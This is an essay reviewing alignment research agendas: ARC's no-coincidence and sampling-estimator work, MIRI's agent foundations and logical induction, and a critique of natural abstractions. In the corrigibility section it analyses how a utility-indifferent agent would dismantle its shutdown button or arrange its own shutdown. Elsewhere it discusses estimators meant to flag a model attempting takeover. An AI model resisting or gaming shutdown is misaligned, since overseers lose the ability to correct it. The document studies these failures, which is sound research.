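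(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect 1,024 of them to give outputs that also do. The probability that none do is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so any circuit with this property almost certainly has special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The advice would describe the structure, and V would accept only if such a structure could plausibly explain the property.

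ARC discarded several earlier versions. The first was about the number of triangles in a random graph. Hilton reports that the principle turned out to be true there, but for an uninteresting reason, because the setting was too simple. The next version was about circuits that output 1 for every input. Many random circuits have a constant output, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is not a remarkable coincidence. V could also ignore the advice, try a few random inputs and accept if every answer was 1. A third version, about circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs that never output all zeros, prevented this shortcut but did not make random circuits behave randomly enough. Reversible circuits seem to solve that problem as well. Each change removed a trivial way for the conjecture to be true, and ARC made these repairs before any outside critic had to.

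The figure of 99% is essential. One input that breaks the rule is enough to show that a circuit lacks property P, but showing that a circuit has P means ruling out exponentially many inputs. If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever a problem has short proofs for one answer, it also has them for the opposite answer. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC. When V has to reject only 99% of random circuits, it only has to detect that something about a circuit looks non-random, so it may accept a circuit that has the right sort of structure but lacks P.

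The evidence so far is slight. ARC generated small circuits with property P and found the reason obvious at a glance, but this may not hold for large circuits. Some readers of the announcement thought the conjecture must be false, since many true statements have no proof shorter than checking every case. ARC replied that a reason need not be a proof, and that the principle covers only facts far too unlikely to be expected by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms under an additional assumption, though Hilton did not see why that assumption should be true.

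ARC wrote that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and "pivot to a new research direction". Few research groups have made such a commitment about such a precise claim. But a refutation is probably out of reach, which weakens the commitment. If NP = coNP, every circuit with property P has a short proof of it, V can check that proof, and the conjecture is true (assuming, as ARC does, that random circuits almost never have the property). A refutation would therefore prove NP ≠ coNP, which would in turn prove P ≠ NP and settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Proving the conjecture may be no easier, since ARC suspects that, if true, it does not follow from the standard axioms of mathematics.

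Nobody appears to have settled the conjecture by early December 2026. ARC said in 2025 that it had not worked on the conjecture directly for some time. A critic might do better to refute it by relying on a widely believed assumption. ARC would then have to decide whether that was enough, and would also want to check that the fault was not in the conjecture's wording.

### The matching sampling principle

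ARC then adopted a standard much easier to test. Researchers usually estimate a network's average behavior by sampling, which means running it on random inputs and averaging the results. According to the matching sampling principle, an estimator that works from the network's structure can do at least as well with the same amount of computation.

Such an estimator has to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. Winer's working rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. His example is the question of how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Write λ(i) = +1 if i has an even number of them and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The goal is to estimate the average

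S = (λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(2³⁰)) / 2³⁰

Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with an even number of factors and 480 with an odd number. The values of λ then add up to 40. Sampling divides this total by 1,000 and gives 0.04, on the assumption that the other billion numbers are similar. The mechanistic estimator starts from the presumptions that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing the value for one number doesn't help predict the value for another. Its estimate therefore starts at 0 and is corrected only for the numbers checked. It divides 40 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000004.

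If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, its true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero. An estimate based on 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03, so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times more accurate, but it depends entirely on the two presumptions. Mathematicians had proved the first long before Winer wrote. Winer noted that the second was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which does at least imply that the total stays about as small as coin flips would make it.

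If λ had been biased for a reason nobody had noticed, sampling would have detected the bias, but the mechanistic estimator would have missed it. ARC bets that every such bias has a reason, and that the estimator can use that reason once someone supplies it as advice. This is a form of the no-coincidence principle that researchers can test one problem at a time.

ARC found a flaw in its first formal statement of the principle. The advice was supposed to explain the network, but it could simply state the right answer, and the estimator could copy it. ARC fixed this by requiring the same advice to work for many questions. Let θ be the network's weights, π the advice, c a randomly chosen question and x a random input. The estimator G has as much time as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, and π can be at most a constant factor longer than θ. The requirement is

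E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over questions. The right side is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. Putting one answer in the advice no longer helps, because the advice is too short to list the answers to every question.

ARC asks the estimator only to match sampling because some behaviour is accidental. Suppose a network's output depends on only the first ten bits of its input, and happens to be 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations. The advice can include the fact that only ten bits matter, but nothing explains the 49%, so the estimator has to check the combinations one by one. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure. For this to be useful, someone also has to be able to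 find the advice. A stronger version of the principle requires an algorithm that produces the advice during training, using at most a constant factor more compute than training itself.

### Results on random networks

By November 2025, ARC had estimators that matched sampling on several randomly generated problems, such as how often a random logical formula is true. It also believed it had one for random multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks made of successive layers, with weights chosen at random. The method calculates how averages, variances and more complicated correlations change from each layer to the next. In experiments, it was competitive with sampling, and ARC had a sketch of a proof. In June 2026, Winer called the algorithm one of the "crown jewels" of the approach and said it ran more efficiently than sampling.

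By then, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd had also launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, an open contest to improve on ARC's algorithms for random multilayer perceptrons. Anyone can measure the error of an estimate, whereas in the ELK contest ARC had to judge whether a counterexample defeated a proposal.

A random network has learned nothing, however, so there is no structure to explain and the advice can be empty. These results test whether careful calculation can replace sampling, but not whether explanations exist or whether anyone can find them. The first trained network that ARC seriously attempted had one very wide hidden layer, and only the weights after that layer were trained. In November 2025, ARC had a way to supply the advice for this case but could not yet use it efficiently enough. ARC expected random recurrent networks, which use the same weights repeatedly,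 to be much harder than multilayer perceptrons, and thought solving them might be major progress towards the full principle.

### A new answer to Matolcsi

In 2026, someone who had just returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, replied to Matolcsi's original post. The reply says that ARC's answers had become clearer, bolder and easier to falsify, whether or not Matolcsi would find them more comforting.

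In 2025, ARC was prepared to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was alarming because, as Matolcsi pointed out, "the model tells the truth" might be treated the same way. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system has to be explained. Suppose a chess program is 96.2% less likely to win against a given opponent after losing its queen. ARC's estimator should predict that figure from the two programs and the rules of chess, more accurately than playing many games would. ARC allows only facts about the outside world, such as which name follows "Barack", to come from observation.

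A single explanation of the whole model, about as large as the model itself, is supposed to cover everything the model has learned, which would also remove the problem of how to divide a limited budget for explanation. The estimator can handle accidental details by taking more time on a question, as it does with the ten input bits.

The remaining problem is how to tell facts about the world from facts about the model, and the reply proposes preferring simple facts. A network needs very few parameters to store the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not adopt it. The proposal is plausible, but ARC had not tested it, and the reply puts off the test until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

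Most of these changes repair the agenda. If ARC fails to explain a chess program, it can no longer excuse the failure by saying that the program's behaviour was a brute fact. The reply acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look far more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail, so nobody with his knowledge of the old plan has publicly examined the new one.

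### What would count as failure

Winer's account of the agenda, which he wrote in a personal capacity, lists five ingredients and is frank about how many are missing.

| Ingredient | Progress by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that work from structure instead of samples | Working for random multilayer perceptrons and some other random problems |
| Turning structure learned in training into advice | No non-trivial example fully understood |
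| Handling real-world data | Little work so far, but now a series of definite technical questions |
| Something to align the model to | The most neglected part, with no tests possible for years |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | No exact conjecture, and mostly on the back burner |

The second row matters most because explanations of trained networks would come from it. Winer wrote that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC had hoped for years to use anomaly detection to catch a faked picture of the diamond, but Winer could not begin to say how anomaly detection would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either.

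Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a search like the one that trains a network could also explain it. He thinks this is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. His 2021 estimate of 25–50% was for an easier target, a strategy with no plausible failure story. He writes that because the bet is now specific and falsifiable, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6–12 months if it is going to fail.

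That means the answer should come between early 2027 and the summer. Christiano did not say what would indicate failure, but he and his colleagues have mentioned several results that could.

The most concrete test involves AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One has only 432 parameters. In a reply in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, ARC said that explaining these networks would be a huge milestone and that it can't yet explain even the simplest. If it still can't by the summer of 2027, that would be strong evidence against the second bet, at least in its present form. Success would also come close to what Matolcsi asked for in 2025, if one method worked across several tasks.

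Another possible sign is how quickly the time needed to explain a network grows with its size. In the same reply, ARC says it is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training does. Researchers could check this by explaining a series of increasingly large networks and comparing the growth in explanation time with the growth in training time. A method that takes ten times as long as training at every size might still be worth improving, but one that takes ten times as long for a small network and a thousand times as long for a larger one would meet ARC's condition for giving up.

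ARC could still explain away either result. Failing to find an explanation doesn't show that none exists, so almost nothing would refute the first bet. ARC could also defend the second by blaming its current estimators or a shortage of time. That excuse is weaker than it would have been a few years ago, because ARC now uses AI extensively in its technical work and plans to automate as much of that work as it can.

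The missing definition of "mechanistic" also leaves ARC to decide what counts as success. One commenter on Christiano's post claimed to have already explained the AlgZoo networks and to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network, 95.3019%, from its weights. The commenter's code was private, so other readers could not check this. Even with the code, they would have needed a clear rule for telling an explanation from a very thorough measurement.

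Another objection in the comments would apply even if ARC succeeded completely: whether an action is aligned depends on what people wanted and what happens in the world, and the network's weights record neither. Christiano answers that developers could use the estimator to predict how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated. The estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, just as the estimated chance of winning a chess game should fall when a program stops trying to win. This doesn't help with a takeover that no investigation would reveal. To handle that case, ARC would have to refer to the diamond itself and not just to evidence of it, and Christiano says his ideas for doing this are far from a complete story.

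According to the introduction to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If that happens, a failure that becomes clear only in the summer of 2027 might leave ARC little time to try anything else. ARC could make the test more precise by announcing in advance which AlgZoo networks it means to explain and by what date, how much computation it will allow, and how accurate the estimates must be on questions that someone else chooses afterwards.

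## Agent foundations: criticizing work that aims at understanding

ARC wants its theory to produce algorithms that developers can run on a trained network. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was not aiming for such algorithms when it began its agent foundations programme. An agent here is a system that pursues goals by reasoning about the consequences of its actions. MIRI thought that nobody understood agents well enough to design a safe one, and that researchers should clear up the basic confusions first. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the aim as an agent that reliably pursues some set of objectives, even in situations its programmers never envisioned.

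Nate Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that the institute's researchers chose problems by imagining they had a computer the size of Jupiter and looking for obstacles to designing a safe AI that would remain. One such obstacle is self-trust. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it considers building a successor that uses the same rules of proof. To trust the successor, it would have to prove that whatever those rules prove is true. Theorems by the logicians Gödel and Löb imply that no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself. People more or less trust their own reasoning, so some kind of self-trust is possible, but nobody had a good theory of it.

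### Logical induction

Another confusion concerns mathematics that an agent hasn't worked out. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows logically from what it already knows. If a statement has a proof, the reasoner has to give the statement a probability of 1, even if finding the proof would take a million years.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI found a method called logical induction that drops this assumption. It treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. A share in a mathematical statement pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the share's price is the probability the method assigns to the statement. Each day a theorem prover settles a few more statements, while computer programs trade shares in the rest. The prices must prevent any program running in polynomial time from making unlimited profits while risking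 only a limited amount.

Suppose the market keeps charging 0.20 for shares in statements such as "the digit of π at this distant position is a 5". About one digit in ten seems to be a 5. A program could sell a share in each statement for 0.20 and pay out 1 about a tenth of the time, making 0.10 per share on average. Its profits would grow without limit, so the price can't stay at 0.20. Unless the traders have a fast way to compute the digits, the price has to settle near 0.10. By similar reasoning, the prices of a statement and its negation must add up to 1 in the long run. MIRI's earlier methods could learn patterns or follow logical rules, but Soares reported that the simple ways of doing each did not work together.

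The algorithm is far too slow to use, but Soares wasn't looking for a practical one. He hoped for a theory that would help people understand systems that reason about mathematics and long computations, as probability theory helps them understand machine learning. He also thought that an AI's whole task could be seen as reasoning about a computation it can't carry out. Let f(a) be how good the world would be if the AI took action a. The AI has to find an action that makes f(a) large, although it can't calculate f exactly. Choosing the right f is also a problem. For example, if two copies of a program have to decide whether to cooperate, each should reason that the other will do as it does. But the program's code already fixes the choice, so each copy has to reason about what would follow from a choice that is logically impossible.

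### Why counterexamples have little to attack

A breaker can't tell a failure story about logical induction, because it is a proven result that doesn't include a safety plan. Even a solution to one of the programme's problems may not be what its researchers are looking for. A reviewer suggested that an agent could trust its successors for any fixed number of generations if its designers kept adding axioms. Soares agreed that this helped in a sense, but said that MIRI didn't want to build such agents and was studying the obstacle as a sign that the theory of reasoning was missing something.

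Demski's builder–breaker game gives a reason to do this research, since players keep getting stuck on words like "agent", but it doesn't show which theory would help them. Critics therefore questioned MIRI's rate of progress, the relevance of its work to real AI, and its assumption that a theory of the right kind exists.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy examined five recent results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about uncertainty over logical facts, and the other was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. Each of the four written papers had two reviewers from among Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and one or two from a group of outside experts, made up of seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet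 written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it, after a presentation.

The reviewers found the work overall "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' view by saying the total output was comparable to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against giving it $1.5 million a year for two years. It called its judgement of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic adviser.

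MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Before the reviews, Soares gave these probabilities for the outside experts' verdicts:

| Subject of the paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that respect logic | 20% | 60% | 20% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Predictions when feedback is delayed | 35% | 57% | 8% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
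| Optimal predictors (unfinished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Self-reference in a theorem prover | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive to its one outside reviewer |

Soares predicted the general reception correctly but underrated the paper that did best. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer found several gaps in the main proof of the paper on delayed feedback, but suspected that the authors could repair them. Soares called the proof "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

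If reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made progress, their reaction is hardly evidence about progress. Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect this in an email that Soares published with his reply. Yudkowsky wrote that the techniques people eventually use will probably have cores so simple that reviewers think they could have invented them, and that a difficult-looking proof was more likely a sign that MIRI was "flailing around". On this view, reviewers' opinions of how hard the mathematics was could hardly count against the programme. But Yudkowsky wrote this before the reviews, so he wasn't inventing an excuse for bad ones.

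Soares said he would be very surprised if an adviser understood precisely why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood the paper on probabilities that respect logic, and still thought the result had no bearing on the question. This condition is fair, but hard to meet, because MIRI had trouble explaining why it cared. One adviser could only guess at the reasons, and Soares replied that the guess missed his main ones. He said his reasons were hard to explain because they rested on "inchoate mathematical intuitions", and he hoped that a track record of solving problems, or failing to, would make those intuitions easier to judge.

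The logical induction result soon changed Open Philanthropy's decision. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed the result very favourably. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall, but saw a much stronger case that the research might turn out to be extremely valuable. So expert opinion could move in MIRI's favour, and the 2016 review had lacked outside opinions on the result that mattered most.

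### Dewey's assessment

After spending more than 100 hours trying to write down why the research mattered, Dewey (2017) settled for a simple version of the argument in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*. In this version, advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and at some point people may be unable to correct it. If its designers lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason, they will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic.

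Dewey accepted much of this, but doubted that MIRI's theory would supply the missing account. He found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, was the closest thing to what MIRI wanted, and it had not been applicable to real systems. Few AI researchers supported the work either. Dewey gave a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. Since they probably would do other research, he lowered this to 10%.

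He acknowledged that a lack of supporters can be misleading. For example, he thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. He still gave the lack of support weight here because Open Philanthropy's advisers understood the alignment problem and weren't convinced.

In a reply, Soares compared the mistakes he feared to the decision in the early 1970s to have the C language mark the end of a string with a special character instead of storing its length, which has caused security holes for decades. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already had, and offered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful theory. Dewey then asked which failures the research would prevent. MIRI answered that it had many predictable failures in mind, such as a system that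 misleads its programmers, but expected the theory to help with all of them in a general way, usually without a simple link between one research problem and one failure.

That answer is reasonable for basic science, but a critic can't use it to trace a failure back to a faulty component. Christiano made a related point in the comments, after someone objected that his approach might look more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had scrutinized it. He replied that it was also much more concrete, and so easier to criticize. He had offered definitions of what people would want after long reflection, and critics had argued about whether those definitions captured human values. MIRI's counterpart, coherent extrapolated volition, had avoided such criticism because it was "sufficiently vague".

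Both had a point. Dewey based much of his case for the 10% figure on the idea, taken largely from Christiano's writing, that a system could learn to reason from human examples. Within about a year, Christiano had decided that iterated amplification needed fundamental additions, so Dewey had compared MIRI's vague programme with a concrete one whose worst problem he didn't yet know about.

### Realism about rationality

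In 2018, Richard Ngo questioned the programme's main assumption, which he called realism about rationality. He explained it by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an equation and prove things about it, but biologists can't write a simple equation for fitness, because it depends on everything about an organism and its surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum, while Ngo thought it was more like fitness, since human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy.

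If Ngo was right, a whole family of hoped-for theories would fail together, so his doubt is the closest critics came to attacking a claim the research depends on. People disagree about whether the research does depend on it. One defender of MIRI-style research called the description a straw man, and wrote that rejecting realism entirely would hardly change their view of the research's importance. Another writer distinguished two reasons for doing the research. A precise theory might let someone build an agent they understood, or researchers might merely become less confused, and so better at predicting and fixing problems, without ever having exact equations. Ngo's doubt is a serious problem for the plan to build from a theory, but much less so for the hope of reducing confusion, which is also harder to test because nobody has a measure of confusion.

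By 2026 Ngo was working on agent foundations himself and endorsed something close to the view he had criticized. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argued that deep scientific theories can apply far beyond the cases that inspired them, and that most alignment research had given up looking for one. When a commenter objected that intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, someone, evidently Ngo, replied that people could have said the same before Newton, Darwin or Turing. A subject that nobody understands looks just like one that is really messy. This is a good reason not to give up early, but the examples are all successes, so they can't show how often such searches fail.

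Ngo also criticized Open Philanthropy's early grants. He argued that MIRI deserved generous funding just for recognizing the dangers of AI years before others, and that Dewey had instead deferred to researchers who didn't yet take advanced AI seriously. This criticism applies more to some of the outside reviewers than to the advisers. Dewey said the advisers' opinion was probably his most important evidence about researchers' lack of interest, and that the advisers genuinely understood why alignment matters. MIRI's early recognition of the problem is also only modest evidence that it had found the way to solve it.

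### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky answered the demand for relevance in a 2018 dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem". It takes place in a world where people want to reach the Moon but have no Newtonian mechanics. A researcher studies cannonballs fired so fast that they would circle a perfectly round Earth with no air. A sceptic objects that the Earth has air and that nobody plans to travel by cannonball. The researcher answers that nobody knows where to point a rocket to reach the Moon, even in the simplest imaginable case, and that stronger engines and better steering won't help until they can state that problem properly. Ngo (2026) notes in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* that the character who represents Yudkowsky repeatedly warns against drawing direct links from the research to its applications.

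Almost any programme could use this defence. A numerologist in the same world could say that people can't aim at the Moon until they understand its number, and that asking for applications is premature. Readers side with the cannonball researcher because they know that Newton's theory exists and works. The analogy therefore assumes what Ngo's 2018 criticism questioned.

A contemporary could still have checked some differences between the cannonball problem and numerology. The cannonball problem has a definite answer, so someone who gets it wrong can be corrected. The same is true of logical induction. The cannonball researcher can also argue that anyone who can't solve the easy case can't solve the real one. MIRI's version of this argument is weaker. People cope with unproved mathematics and trust their own reasoning without a theory of either, so failing to solve the idealized problem doesn't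 prevent a system from working. Soares claimed that it prevents developers from knowing that the system is safe. He argued that if a method fails in its ideal form, a rough approximation to it probably won't work well either. That is plausible, but nobody has proved it for the problems MIRI chose.

### A shutdown button that failed on paper

Stating a problem exactly can also let researchers refute their own ideas, as MIRI did with corrigibility. A corrigible AI accepts correction, including being switched off. In a 2015 paper, Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to give an agent goals that make it shut down when someone presses a button. The agent should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and any agents it builds should obey the button too.

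Suppose the agent normally maximizes a score N, and after a press it maximizes a score S, which rewards shutting down. If it expects a higher score from N, it has a reason to guard the button, and if it expects a higher score from S, it has a reason to press it. Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adds a payment that cancels the difference. For an action a, the payment after a press is

θ(a) = E[N | a, no press] − E[S | a, press]

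where E means the expected value. If p is the probability of a press, the agent's expected score is

(1 − p) × E[N | a, no press] + p × (E[S | a, press] + θ(a)) = E[N | a, no press]

The chance of a press has dropped out of the agent's calculation, so the agent gains nothing merely by making a press more or less likely. But the calculation now counts only cases where nobody presses the button. The agent will take the button apart for spare wire if that helps its work even slightly, because losing the button matters only in cases it ignores. For the same reason, it has no reason to avoid building helpers that lack a button.

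The formula also gives the agent a reason to have itself switched off. Suppose its project has an even chance of being worth 10 or 0. If nobody ever presses the button, the expected score is 5. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the project fails, every case without a press is a success, so the expected score rises to 10 even though the project is no more likely to succeed.

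Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that Armstrong's original proposal "completely failed to work", but counted it as a lot of progress compared with vague talk about off switches. The 2015 paper did not show that any proposal met all the requirements, and left the problem open. This is an unusually exact use of the builder–breaker method. Anyone can calculate the failure, and later designers know what to avoid. Such exact criticism was possible because the researchers had specified what a button should do, which nobody had done for an understanding of agency. Dewey noted that corrigibility had interested AI researchers much more than MIRI's work on ideal reasoning had.

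### MIRI's verdict on its own research

Soares had said that a track record would help people judge the programme. He had also bet that basic research could influence what kind of advanced AI came first, and that bet has gone badly. In his second 2026 essay, Ngo wrote that AI had come much closer to general intelligence without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. MIRI's leaders had become gloomy well before then. In 2021, a colleague summarized Yudkowsky's view that nothing, including MIRI's research, had made much difference relative to the size of the problem.

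In January 2024, MIRI announced that its priorities were now policy, public communication and research, in that order. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It would continue some technical research, but had become more pessimistic that this work would produce results soon enough unless policy gave researchers more time.

MIRI thus blamed a shortage of time and did not conclude that its theories were wrong. Researchers on any slow programme can give that explanation. But Open Philanthropy's advisers had warned in 2016 that the work was a poor bet if deep learning advanced quickly, and MIRI came close to conceding the point when it changed its priorities. An agenda can be a bad choice for the time available even if every idea in it is sound.

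### The comparison with continental philosophy

In 2026, a researcher who had worked on alignment for about a year wrote that agent foundations sometimes felt like the continental philosophy they had studied in college. They compared it to the work of writers such as Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who filled his work with graphs and algebraic symbols. The researcher complained that arguments in agent foundations often use a series of metaphors and have assumptions that are hard to find, and that mathematics can then make a loose idea look more precise than it is. One example was Andrew Critch's work on "boundaries". It begins with ideas such as an employee keeping work separate from private life, and later defines a boundary using Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that statistically separate a system from its surroundings.

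Some commenters thought the essay accused the field of both too little rigour and too much. A field can have both faults, but a critic then has to show which work has which fault. Others named researchers whose writing is precise, and said that analytic philosophy also relies on thought experiments without agreed axioms. One argued that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so only theory can help people see that far ahead. The essay's author mostly agreed, and said the essay was meant to get theorists to state their assumptions, not to dismiss the field.

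Another commenter made a more useful objection. The mathematics of agent foundations is meant to apply to any agent, and since 2022 there have been machines that can at least imitate agents. The commenter asked why nobody was using the theories to study these machines, for example to test whether a language model reasons about mathematics as a logical inductor would, or whether it forms natural abstractions, the simple summaries of the world that, according to one theory, all capable minds will share. The commenter knew of a few papers that attempted something similar, but the work in them consisted mostly of asking models questions.

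There is some disagreement about whether the field should have to answer. In the comments on *What just happened?*, an early contributor to agent foundations called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" with little connection to the AIs now being developed. But Ngo hopes to use it to align neural networks built by people who don't understand intelligence. This goal replaces MIRI's old idea of building a safe AI from theory and makes the programme easier to test, because the theory now has to apply to networks that already exist.

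Dewey said in 2017 that attempts to apply such theories to real systems were most likely to raise his estimate. A researcher could start by deriving from logical induction how a model's confidence in unproved statements should change as it gets more time to think, and measure whether it changes that way. The theory would have to predict something that people who had never heard of it would not expect. It would not be enough for the model to assign a probability of 10% to each possible value of a distant digit of π, since anyone could predict that by simple counting.

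## Natural abstractions: critics who first had to write the agenda down

The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the theory of natural abstractions, which one commenter wanted to see tested on language models. The theory starts from the fact that no mind can track everything. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of its hairs moves, because the effects of single hairs are soon lost in noise. An animal or machine with quite different goals would also benefit from tracking the cat's position. Wentworth hypothesizes that the world has many compact summaries like this, and that very different minds learn approximately the same ones.

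Wentworth wrote in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that the hypothesis, if true, would "dramatically simplify" alignment. One worry in the ELK report was that an AI might predict what happens in the vault using concepts with no simple link to "diamond". If Wentworth is right, a capable predictor probably has a concept of a diamond much like ours, and developers mainly have to find it. In the best case, human values are also a natural abstraction, and even crude ways of pointing an AI at them might work.

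### Nine claims from scattered posts

By early 2023, Wentworth had spread the theory over a large number of posts, many of which added one small piece and stated their theorems only informally. To criticize the theory in *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) first had to assemble it. They met Wentworth to check that they had understood him, and sent him a draft. An appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, lists posts for newcomers to read.

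Jenner and colleagues found that people tended to conflate two hypotheses. One is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The other is that abstractions consist of redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. For example, you can work out how fast a gear is spinning from any small patch of it, but you can't work out the exact speed of one atom from a distant patch. They then divided these hypotheses, and a background assumption, into nine claims.

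| Claim | Support in 2023 |
|---|---|
| 0. The world has good compact summaries | Many examples; hardly disputed in some form |
| 1a. Most minds learn parts of one fairly small set of abstractions | No theorem |
| 1b. The abstractions in this set are distinct and don't blend into each other | No theorem |
| 1c. Any general-purpose mind can learn nearly all of them | No theorem |
| 1d. Humans and machine learning models both use them | No theorem; mixed experiments |
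| 2a. They depend only on redundant information | Proof sketches linking it to two other plausible definitions |
| 2b. Two particular formulas capture redundancy | Rough sketches; Wentworth was less sure of this than of most claims |
| 2c. Most information is not redundant | No theorem |
| 2d. This is because influences are local and noise destroys most information | Informal argument |

Writing the claims out separately exposed some that readers could easily overlook, such as Claim 1b. A mind might track a gear's speed and its temperature, or some mixture of the two, such as twice the speed plus three times the temperature. Any patch of the gear reveals all of these. If each mind chose its own mixture, they would all be using redundant information but would have no concepts in common. As of 2023, the mathematics described the redundant information only as a whole, so it gave no reason to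 expect minds to divide it in the same way.

### Where the theorems fell short

Wentworth's best-known result, the telephone theorem, is about a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Roughly, the information that survives far along the chain settles into a fixed quantity that every later link carries. Wentworth had also made a related claim, that far-away information can be summarized by far fewer numbers than the system contains, and called it "basically proven". Jenner and colleagues wrote out a full proof of the telephone theorem and pointed out that the theorem does not limit how many numbers the summary needs.

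They also found three gaps that more careful proofs of the same results would not fill. One is that the theorems measure information but not the work needed to extract it. Encryption scrambles a message without losing information, so the scrambled text and the original count as the same "abstraction", even though nobody without the key can recover the original. Similarly, an AI could share all our concepts in this sense, and we could still be unable to read them.

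The definitions also depend on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are either both one metre to the left of a mark or both one metre to the right. Physicists may describe such a pair by the two positions, or by the midpoint and the distance between the particles. With the first description, we can infer each position from the other, so the information is redundant. With the second, the redundancy disappears, because the distance is always zero and tells us nothing about the midpoint.

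Finally, the telephone theorem holds only in the limit of infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone standing beside the gear, but noise wipes out information about that speed long before it reaches another galaxy, so a theory about infinite distance leaves out most of the concepts people use.

The lack of experiments worried Jenner and colleagues most. Wentworth considered the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, and had developed the theory to test it. In April, September and December 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon, but nearly two years after announcing the project he had published no major test. Jenner and colleagues also doubted that researchers needed a theory of abstraction before they could formalize ideas like "values". They noted that probability theory rests on measure theory in a similar way, yet people do a great deal of useful probability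 without measure theory.

### What Wentworth conceded

Wentworth agreed with much of this in the comments. He accepted that the theory ignored how minds represent information and said addressing this had been his main project for the past month. He accepted the objection about infinite limits and later added that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. He also agreed that several key claims lacked theorems and that he had been overexcited when he called one of them basically proven.

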